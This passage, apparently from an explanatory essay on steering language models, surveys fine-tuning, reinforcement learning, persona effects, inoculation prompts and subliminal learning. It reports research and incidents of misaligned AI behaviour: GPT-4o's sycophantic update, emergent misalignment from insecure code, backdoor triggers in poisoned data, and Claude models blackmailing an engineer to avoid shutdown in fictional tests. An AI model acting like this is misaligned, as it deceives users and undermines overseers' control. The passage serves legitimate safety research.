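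The calculation is the same whether the first activation tracks annoyed customers, the word "cold", or something that has no name. In a full-sized model, an algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. It computes the gradient entry for every weight in a single backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each site.

So the algorithm in behaviour-only training reads every weight and activation inside the model, but it doesn't need a human description of them. The gradient it uses describes only the effect of small changes. In the example, the predicted fall in loss is 0.33 and the actual fall is 0.32, and a larger step would widen the error. The gradient also covers only the loss on the current training texts, so the gradient for the soup sentence doesn't show whether the model will now tell a user to pay a wrong bill.

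### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts and pairs each with the response she wants, which a person or a model may have written. The model processes a prompt $x$ together with its response $a$, and the loss adds up the errors on the response's tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,a)\in D}\;\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t},\,x)$$

$D$ is the set of examples, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. This is the pre-training loss applied to text that somebody chose. The algorithm updates the weights after each small batch, and the developer checks the result on examples she has set aside. To save computation, she may freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. She may also mix in ordinary tasks so that the model doesn't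 forget how to do them.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated this procedure without reading the model's activations at any step. Their system starts from one example of unwanted behaviour, writes many prompts likely to produce the same behaviour, along with harmless prompts that look similar, and fine-tunes the model on good responses to both. One behaviour they targeted was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On another research group's sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 68% to 42%, while its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 52.9% to 52.4%.

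That shows it is possible to steer a pattern without understanding it. Side effects were less predictable. When the researchers applied fine-tuning settings that suited the Qwen model to Llama-3.1-8B, with a simple fixed mix of data, its score on the same general test dropped from 46% to 12%.

### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example of the right answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cycle behind ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the algorithm makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. In its simplest form the update is

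$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt. If two responses earn 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the algorithm multiplies their gradients by +0.3 and −0.3. The gradient is the one that supervised fine-tuning would use if $y$ were a training example. Reinforcement learning therefore amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own responses, towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

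The number $r$ is the only feedback the model gets, so a rater's reasons for preferring one response can't affect training unless they change the ratings. Where no automatic check exists, $r$ can come from a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from pairs. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

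$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ scales the comparison between the model and this copy. In training to reduce sycophancy, $y_w$ might be a response that maintains a correct answer after the user objects, and $y_l$ one that abandons it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, to produce $y_w$ rather than $y_l$.

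### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much broader test, which began in Anthropic's Fellows Program. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce it. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor, received the scores and tried again. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

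The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares they closed across three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the geometric mean zero.

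| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Target model | Gap closed | Larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B (4.5×) |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
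| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B (1.8×) |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B (3.7×) |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B (4.7×) |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B (2.7×) |
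| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |

Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, tested a model that was using software tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a larger model, where it again reduced the failure.

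Their most independent test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool they hadn't used to select any of these methods. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario and talks to the target for one, three or five turns, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, though the size of the gain varied. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, even though the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

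For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures submitted 30 ideas covering seven of them, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

The comparison between humans and agents was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test an idea and revise it, while each agent result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Some summaries make the difference look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their ideas. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

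The check on side effects was also weak. It tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following with so few questions that it could miss a fall of about ten points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### Whether the winning methods used the model's internals

At least one method, the winning one for sycophancy, used the model's internal activations. It made a frozen copy of the model, pushed the copy's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, and trained the original to imitate the result. The finished model contains no steering vector, but an agent had to find a direction to train it.

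Chen and colleagues reran that search under tighter rules, which gives a rough idea of how much using the model's internals helped. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, with any data they liked, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the full output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4%. The increase from 18.7% to 26.4% can't be attributed to activation steering alone, because the restricted runs also excluded DPO, reinforcement learning and merging weights, and each search ran only once.

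The winning method for deception was plain supervised fine-tuning. It recorded the model's answers to neutral questions, then trained the model to give the same answers when the user offered a tip for a pleasing reply or slipped a false statement into the text. The agent restricted training to the attention blocks, citing earlier research that language models generally store factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, so this choice did not require examining this particular model. The best human proposal for deception used nearly the same training. Its author had based the diagnosis partly on a patching experiment, in which activations from a neutral prompt made the same model much more resistant to pressure.

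Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 24% used activation steering, and on jailbreaks the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a refusal direction. The main experiment therefore doesn't show that using outputs alone works as well as using both outputs and internals.

A smaller experiment in the same work used only outputs. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and it could write training data but not choose the training method. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap with roughly 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the search optimised for the Petri score, so that score isn't an independent test, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

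### What the loss leaves undetermined

A model can easily pass a jailbreak test by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, whose score doesn't reward a model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods that passed closed 28.6%.

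Even the methods that passed such checks didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the agents had only one to work on. In a prompt-injection run, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had trained for. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so training had made the model worse on the latter. Using several benchmarks rules out more wrong solutions, but not all of them, because a loss depends only on what a model does with the texts used to compute it.

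The two-weight model shows why. Suppose training on the soup sentence stops when "warmed" reaches a probability of 0.95. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 3$ achieve this. The model that started at (−1, 0.5) ends up at (0.8, 1.4). If pre-training had left it at (1, −3.5) instead, it would have had the same probability at every training step, starting from 0.18, and ended at (2.8, −2.6). The two versions' answers to the training sentence are identical. But on a new sentence with activations (0, 1), the original version gives "warmed" a probability of 0.80 and the alternative gives it 0.07.

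Training added (1.8, 0.9) to the weights in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from their values after pre-training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar effect in small real networks. They pre-trained 278 models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The training data never included a city's coordinates, so each model had to learn its own map.

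Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. Median accuracy on new problems of the same kind was 89%. On problems that mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had nearly the same pre-training loss. Only 2 of the 15 models that generalised best were among the 27 with the lowest loss. A probe applied before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better, though far from perfectly. The top tenth of models by probe score included 7 of the 15.

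To test whether the internal map caused the better generalisation, Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the activations of one of the best models at one layer, before and during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed problems rose to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to match the good model's outputs made the outputs more alike but left accuracy at about 7%. Copying activations also improved generalisation in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

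This is direct evidence that information about a model's internals can help predict what training will do when its outputs can't. It is uncertain how much of this holds for the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of differently seeded models drift apart during training, then converge again faster in larger models and never in smaller ones. Models with similar predictions may still work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a very small model trained on the same text in the same order learned to handle ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the seed also changes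 which jailbreaks succeed after identical safety training.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Ratings also leave some behaviour unspecified, since very different responses can earn the same reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had the unintended effect of making the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

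OpenAI gave its early assessment a week later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

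Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. Each signal's ratings are unchanged, but training now favours flattery. It also strengthens whatever in the model makes flattery more likely, which may affect conversations about other subjects.

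Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

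So OpenAI could steer the model into the problem and out of it again without knowing what had changed inside, but it failed to predict the side effect or catch it in time. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* blames the reliance on outputs, and argues that good interpretability tools might have let OpenAI trace its testers' unease to a cause before the release. Goodfire has a commercial stake in that argument and doesn't show that any tool available in April 2025 could have done this.

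A simpler remedy already existed, since researchers had published tests for sycophancy in 2023. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process. They should help with sycophancy, which OpenAI's guidelines discouraged and which the company had been discussing as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but they wouldn't help with a side effect that nobody had thought to test for.

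## Steering with what the model learned from human text

A developer would therefore like to guess, before training, what side effects a change will bring. If the model was trained on human writing, the traits that tend to occur together in that writing are a rough guide. For example, a character who eats cold soup without complaint is usually also polite to waiters and slow to write angry letters. A model that predicts such text well has to learn these associations as well as the individual traits.

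Many groups of behaviours that occur together in human text have ordinary names. If a writer puts "Sam is easy-going" at the top of a story, the model can have Sam eat the soup without complaint and later shrug off a missed train, although she mentioned neither. "Easy-going" goes with these behaviours in a great deal of fiction, so she doesn't have to list them or find anything in the network. These associations can also produce behaviour she doesn't want. Training a model on patient diners could lead it to give bad advice about wrong bills, because the same sort of person would give that advice.

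### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model provides a rule for predicting what training will do. According to the theory, training on an example with input $x$ and output $y$ makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in response to $x$, even in situations unrelated to the example.

A strict version of the idea treats each example as evidence, in the sense of Bayes' rule:

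$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Here $c$ is a character the assistant might be, and $P(c)$ is how much weight the model gives that character before training. Suppose the example shows the assistant slipping a security hole into a user's program without mentioning it. With invented numbers:

| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the hole unasked | Weight after | Weight after, if the user asked for the hole |
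|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 26% | 90% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 46% | 8% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 29% | 2% |

A second example of the same kind would raise the malicious character's weight to 60%. Malicious characters do many harmful things besides writing bad code, so the change would also appear in the model's other behavior. If the user had asked for the flawed code, all three characters would have written it about equally often, so their weights would stay the same.

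Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from training on plain statements. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though the training included no examples of it doing so. Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

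Anthropic thinks the strict version goes too far. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message. In one example where heads led to the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same model was close to even across 50 such messages. If the model were only predicting what users write, the assistant's preferences should not affect the result.

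The theory is also hard to refute because few observations would count against it. Anthropic treats a chatbot's humanlike behaviour as evidence for the theory. When a chatbot makes a mistake few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Anthropic's explanation, which may be right, is that the network played the character badly.

Even a correct account of the assistant's character might not explain everything the model does. Anthropic imagines a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows what happened and lies about it. It could instead learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character lies, but the user is still misled, and someone who studied only the usual character wouldn't find the cause.

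### Insecure code, and the same code for a class

Much of the interest in personas comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% better indicates how far the effect spread, because the researchers had picked the 8 questions for their interesting answers.

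As a control, they kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in models trained on this version. The models had learned to write nearly the same code in both cases, so the difference must come from the requests. This matches the prediction in the last column of the table.

Later work found that the effect was more limited. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but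 only 2 of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. In 5 of the 7 runs that showed the effect, such a copy had learned at least 90% of the task. A developer could therefore avoid most of the problem by stopping earlier, without a theory of characters, but would still need a test for misalignment to know when to stop.

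The classroom control also looks weaker in a smaller model. Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and collected 400 answers from each trained version. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the classroom version, the opposite of the expected order. A finer measurement did show the expected difference. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards a set of misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the classroom version, by about 7% of the push the two had in common. But a step on ordinary friendly chat pushed harder than either, so this measurement can't mainly reflect the implied motive.

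Nadaf compares the persona explanation with another, in which misalignment spreads beyond the narrow task as a by-product of optimisation. On that view, training changes whatever weights help with the task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour. If the persona explanation is right, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over several subjects should increase misalignment, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one. If misalignment is a by-product, it should decrease. Nadaf found more misalignment with four subjects, which favours the persona explanation, though only in this one model.

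### How far a trait spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is stronger on prompts closer to the training data, whereas a real character would carry its faults into every subject. They collected 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average activation of the training prompts, then trained the models and scored their answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

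For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed untrained models to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08 in these models, and the researchers conclude that the training had not produced a general evil persona. But the average includes −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so distance did correlate with harm in some prompted models, though not always in the same direction.

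Format also mattered. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Nobody used the persona theory to predict the size of this drop, but a defender of the theory could reasonably argue that format is part of what a text implies about its writer, since someone who tells a patient something dangerous looks worse than someone who writes a function with a wrong rule in it.

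Li and colleagues' forecast relies on reading the model's internal state, which supports the claim that such reading helps people predict side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards.

Outputs alone can also give a forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, and measured how often the trait appeared there and on other subjects. The two rates, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, roughly followed

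$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the invented values $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that is unsafe on 50% of medical questions would be unsafe on 31% of questions about home repairs. If it were unsafe on 84% of medical questions, it would be unsafe on 54% of the repair questions.

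For each pair of subjects, the five models fell close to the same line despite coming from different families. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out and predicted its results from the others, the line accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so reducing the spread also reduced the learning. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers. In the example above, $\beta = 0.3$ would lower the 54% to 42%. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

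Choosing layers by depth requires only a rough idea of where a pattern is. The forecast doesn't require even that, but someone has to measure a line for each pair of subjects, so a developer who never thought of wrong bills would have no line for them.

### Harmless data and inoculation prompts

Even a harmless text can imply something unexpected about its author. Anthropic cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (December 2025) in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. People used those bird names in the nineteenth century, and the model answered other questions as if it were still that century.

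That connection is easy to see in hindsight, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report a less obvious one in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to questions about art, music and literature. The answers expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, although few readers would take such tastes as a sign of malice. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

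Tan and colleagues mainly study a way to keep one trait in a dataset from spreading to a model's other answers. The developer begins every training example with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes it after training. In their simplest test, they rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

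The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment from the datasets of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but no flaw in it didn't help. Tan and colleagues therefore think the classroom control worked as an accidental inoculation.

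They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The two-weight soup model shows how this could happen. Its gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the training answer. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.18 to 0.95 before training starts, that factor falls from 0.82 to 0.05, about one-sixteenth of its original size.

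By analogy, the developer of patient diners might begin each training story with "You believe that nobody should ever complain". The stories would still teach the model how such diners behave, but she would hope that the model gave the advice about wrong bills only when it saw the instruction. She would have to test this, because small differences in wording matter. In the insecure-code experiments, instructions that mentioned malice removed almost all of the misalignment, while those that mentioned only evil worked somewhat less well. The trait also remains in the model. To their surprise, Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model with a short instruction about writing code.

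In another experiment, the researchers inoculated a model against a hidden trigger without needing to know what the trigger was or which examples were poisoned. The dataset contained 6,000 insecure examples marked with a special string and 6,000 secure ones without it. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" prevented most of the damage. To write that instruction, the researchers did have to suspect that a trigger existed.

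### Writing about AI in the training text

If models take characters from their training text, what people write about AI should affect how an AI assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

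They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written matching synthetic documents for 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
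| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. It also persisted after all four models went through the same post-training. When all were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points.

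The results from the bad examples fit the theory less well. These examples raised misalignment only on the matching scenarios, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This improvement would have been hard to predict from the content of the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Also, a choice between two written options shows what the model expects an AI assistant to do, which may differ from what the model itself does when it has tools and a task.

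### Reasons, stories and near-copies of the test

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved properly in a very similar dilemma. The average rate of misconduct on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

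They then gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and deference to people while it generated the responses, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts took the same sort of action as before, but more often explained the values behind it. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

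In their most efficient dataset, a user faces a hard ethical choice and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. The scenarios don't involve the assistant avoiding shutdown or threatening an engineer. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data improved test scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in such audits.

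Much of the advice data's benefit came from the quality of the reasoning in its answers, rather than from its distance from the test. In the last step of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, which is worse than with near-copies that came with reasons. The near-copies had not gone through the same rewriting, so comparing them with the advice data doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test.

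Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents with no chat demonstrations. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behave well, including many about ordinary difficult conversations. None was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The stories narrate a character's thoughts, so they can show why the character acts as it does. The researchers don't know whether showing these reasons matters, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

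The researchers found that the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, a sign that it hadn't fully taken on the character. They also don't believe these methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in training environments that encourage cheating.

### What a reader can foresee

A developer can use any of these methods without knowing which layers or directions carry a trait. The traits do have internal features, and Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced those behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. But the developer relies on knowing what a text implies to a reader. She has to see that unrequested security holes suggest a bad character, that the same holes in a lesson don't, and that a refusal with reasons reveals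 more about someone than a bare refusal. This grade of understanding consists of naming a pattern and predicting it, without knowing where it is or how it works.

That knowledge may not be enough, since people had been reading stories all their lives and still did not predict emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues point out that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. One explanation is that developers thought of insecure code as a coding dataset and never asked what sort of person writes it. Another is that the answer looks obvious only in hindsight, when people can pick the one character that fits from many plausible ones.

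Later work partly supports each explanation. Researchers used the idea of personas to design interventions that worked. The instruction about an evil assistant reduced misalignment even in the dataset of odd tastes, and the good documents about AI had the intended effect. So a careful reader can often tell which way a change will go, but not how large it will be or where it will fail. The meaning of the texts gave no indication that most open models would resist the insecure code, that the classroom control would fail in a model with 14 billion parameters, or that 10,000 examples of good conduct would barely improve a model's behavior in nearly the same dilemma.

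Researchers could judge this more fairly by asking readers to predict the results before training, then comparing the accuracy of their predictions with that of predictions from Li and colleagues' measure of distance. The odd tastes suggest that readers would sometimes predict badly, because a text may imply something different to a model than to a person.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

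Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that training data can change a model's preferences even when the data contains nothing for a reader to understand. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, so the student picked up the preference from lists that had passed a fairly strict check.

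One proposed explanation is that some tokens are entangled. Suppose a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector with that token's direction, and that the directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.3, 0.95) for "7". A teacher pushed towards "cat" will also write "7" slightly too often. If training on those numbers moves the student's vector by one unit along the direction for "7", the score of "cat" rises by

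$$(0.3,\,0.95)\cdot(1,\,0) = 0.3$$

A person looking at the numbers would notice, at most, a few too many sevens. The link to cats exists only in the weights, so a student model with different weights won't necessarily pick up the trait.

The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per dataset and varied the *rank* of the low-rank adapter, which limits how many independent directions of change training can make in each weight matrix. In one series, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the share was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The student had also seen Qwen's standard opening instruction during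 training, and without that instruction the 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of training with low-rank adapters. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes that other researchers who also found the effect only with these adapters regard the low rank as part of the mechanism. The effect matters to developers either way, because low-rank adapters are a common way to fine-tune. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether low-rank adapters explain those results.

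*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model acting as a judge can pass a trait to a student model through only the scores it gives the student's own attempts, without writing any text for the student to learn from. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was built on another model or from other data.

So a person can read and understand every line of a dataset and still miss a trait that training on it will produce. This is a serious problem for checking training by reading the data, but a smaller one for steering with characters and stories, which still works when the meaning is visible in the text. Ordinary trait names are still somewhat useful even here. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transfer in consistent clusters, although the transfer of any single trait varies a good deal.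 Tan and colleagues also saw early signs that an inoculation prompt naming the trait can reduce the transfer. But a developer has to suspect the trait before she can write that prompt, and she won't find any reason to suspect it by reading the numbers. She would do better to ask which model produced them and what instructions it had.

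## Steering by changing activations

Prompts and training data both steer a model through text. A developer who runs the model herself can also add a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ to an activation $\mathbf{h}$ while the model computes:

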